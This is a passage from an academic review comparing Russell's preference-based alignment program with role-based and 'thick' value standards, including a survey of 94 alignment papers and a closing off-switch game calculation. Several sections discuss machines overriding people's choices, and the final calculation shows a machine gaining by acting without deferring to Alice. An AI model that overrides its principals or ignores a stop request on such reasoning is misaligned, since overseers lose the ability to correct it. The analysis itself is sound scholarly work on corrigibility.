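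Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, go further and ask for machines that judge which ends are worth pursuing. They welcome Russell's move away from fixed objectives but think he stops too early, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Russell's machine would help him count. Wright and Sparks don't think a machine is really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do, so theirs would have to consider whether there is any reason to count grass. Another article by Sparks and Wright (2023) contrasts the economic model of agency with one inspired by Aristotle.

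They agree with Russell that uncertainty is essential but call its role in his theory ad hoc. They think that having the machine respond to reasons would explain why it needs uncertainty and what kind it needs. This is plausible, since anyone who thinks seriously about what is worth doing will often be unsure. But their proposal also gives the machine a new ground for overriding people. A machine with a poor grasp of reasons might decide that a harmless hobby is pointless, or that a patient's refusal is unreasonable. Wright's two proposals are compatible only if respect for a person's own will is among the strongest reasons the machine recognises.

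### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose what they call thick models of value. In philosophy, a thin concept such as "better" only evaluates, while a thick one such as "honest" also describes what it applies to. A thick model restricts what can count as a value or a norm and records how values support one another, without dictating which ones people should hold. Edelman and colleagues group the possible restrictions into four kinds:

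- limiting what values can be about, for example by excluding criteria such as acquiring wealth that serve only as means to something else;
- requiring a connection with real life, such as a community that actually follows the norm;
- testing for usefulness, for example whether honesty benefits people across many situations and points of view;
- requiring each new value or norm to improve on the one it replaces.

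Their main complaint about preferences is that they mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choices look the same. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about RLHF, which treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of feedback. Economists have tried to remove the distortions by excluding choices people make while addicted or poorly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences alone don't show which conditions to exclude, so economists need an outside judgement about what is good for people. This is a strong objection, and a machine that had to tell Alice's real wishes from her cravings would face the same problem. But thick models need outside judgements too, such as whether an entrepreneur who loves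 building companies is pursuing wealth only as a means.

One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, shows how a thick model might work. A language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, citing the Bible. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, they mentioned considerations such as whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of these considerations would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent found both the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win. This shows that people will accept the method, but not that it predicts what they would want in a new situation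 better than their preferences do. Edelman and colleagues describe the overall approach as still mostly theoretical.

They also criticize stating values in ordinary text. An assistant told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and all three fit the word "helpful". Their criticism covers constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count constitutional AI among the first steps towards assistants that follow their role, although Zhi-Xuan is a core contributor to both papers. If the criticism is right, "be a good assistant" is far from a usable standard.

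### A review of 94 alignment papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what alignment researchers mean by values. They started from four influential papers on training AI with human preferences and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The table shows some of the results and how often the two readers gave the same answer.

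| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The readers often disagreed about whether a paper's values were thin or static, so those two figures are unreliable. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the rates they report for individual questions average about 70 per cent.

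The figures for preferences and utility maximisation are more reliable, but they are less surprising given how the papers were selected. All four starting papers describe systems that learn from human preferences, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent to RLHF. The review is good evidence that this branch of alignment research rarely explains what it means by values. It provides less evidence about Russell's program, because most RLHF systems learn a reward function and then optimise it, which is closer to the fixed objectives he rejects than to an assistance game.

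### Moral reasons as preferences

Russell first replies that preferences over whole lives already include moral reasons, just as they include loyalty to colleagues. If the nurse's reasons affect how she ranks complete futures, a machine that learned the ranking would act on those reasons without listing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless cite Russell among those who aim at self-regarding preferences.

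This answers the charge that the program ignores morality, but it makes a moral reason count only as much as the person cares about it. Wright and Sparks object to this because they think a good reason still applies to someone who doesn't care about it. In his reply in Noema, Russell himself seems to rely on such a reason. He writes that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins every time, and that this limits the weight we might give to the belief. A sum of preferences would not guarantee that result if enough people held the belief strongly enough.

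Russell also argues that conflicts require trade-offs whether an AI system, the UN or God makes the decision. He was writing about conflicts between people, but one person's norms can also conflict, as honesty and tact do when a friend asks about a bad haircut. A machine that weighs the two needs something like a utility function over norms. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a broader value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, that explains when honesty matters more and when tact does. This will settle some conflicts, but a machine still has to act when no such value is found.

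### Who chooses the standards

Critics often ask Russell whose values he would put into machines. He answers that machines should learn a separate model of each person, and that putting in values is the mistake he wants to avoid. The question is harder to avoid with role-based standards, because someone has to write them or decide whose judgements the machine learns them from.

The choice matters because standards can be bad. A 1950s bank clerk who followed the norms of the job might have asked a married woman for her husband's signature before lending her money. A machine that served her preferences would have treated her better. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms can encode exclusion and domination, and that social science theories alone cannot determine which norms a system should follow. The danger is greater if standards can overrule the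 person, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that they sometimes should, to support people's relationships and institutions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone affected by a system should negotiate its standards, or that designers should use standards those people would agree to. If people cannot agree and the system hardly affects anyone else, each person can run their own system. For a personal assistant, this gives much of the choice back to the user. *Position* (2026) instead bases a minimum standard on what people want from AI when they reflect, such as accuracy rather than flattery. That is still a kind of preference, though more considered than a click or a rating.

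### Uncertainty about norms

The program's supporters can add that a machine may be as uncertain about norms as about preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and mention formal methods for reasoning with arguments and duties that allow for degrees of uncertainty. In describing a good assistant, they also borrow Russell's idea that a machine should not presume to know what someone prefers. They concede that uncertainty about the utility function may be enough to keep a utility-maximising agent safe, so their case for changing the target has to rest mainly on what would serve people well.

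The dispute is partly mathematical, but it is mainly about whether utility should measure how good an outcome is for Alice, in her own view, or how well the assistant has done its job. Designers could write many role standards as a utility function over complete histories, for example by giving 1 to every history in which the assistant keeps to its standards throughout and 0 to every other. Maximising expected utility would then mean maximising the chance of keeping to them. Expected utility cannot represent an assistant that has no ranking of someone's possible careers, but a machine that served preferences could also leave some options unranked.

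Changing what the number measures also changes the off-switch game. In the earlier example, an act had a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −12, so acting alone was worth 1.2 and deferring to a fairly good judge was worth more. Suppose these numbers now measure how well the act meets the standards of a good assistant, and Alice, who knows her own tastes well, judges those standards correctly only half the time. Deferring to her is then worth

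0.6·0.5·10 − 0.4·0.5·12 = 0.6,

so the machine does better to act without asking her. The designers could prevent this by making it part of the role to stop whenever she says so, whether or not she is a good judge of assistants.
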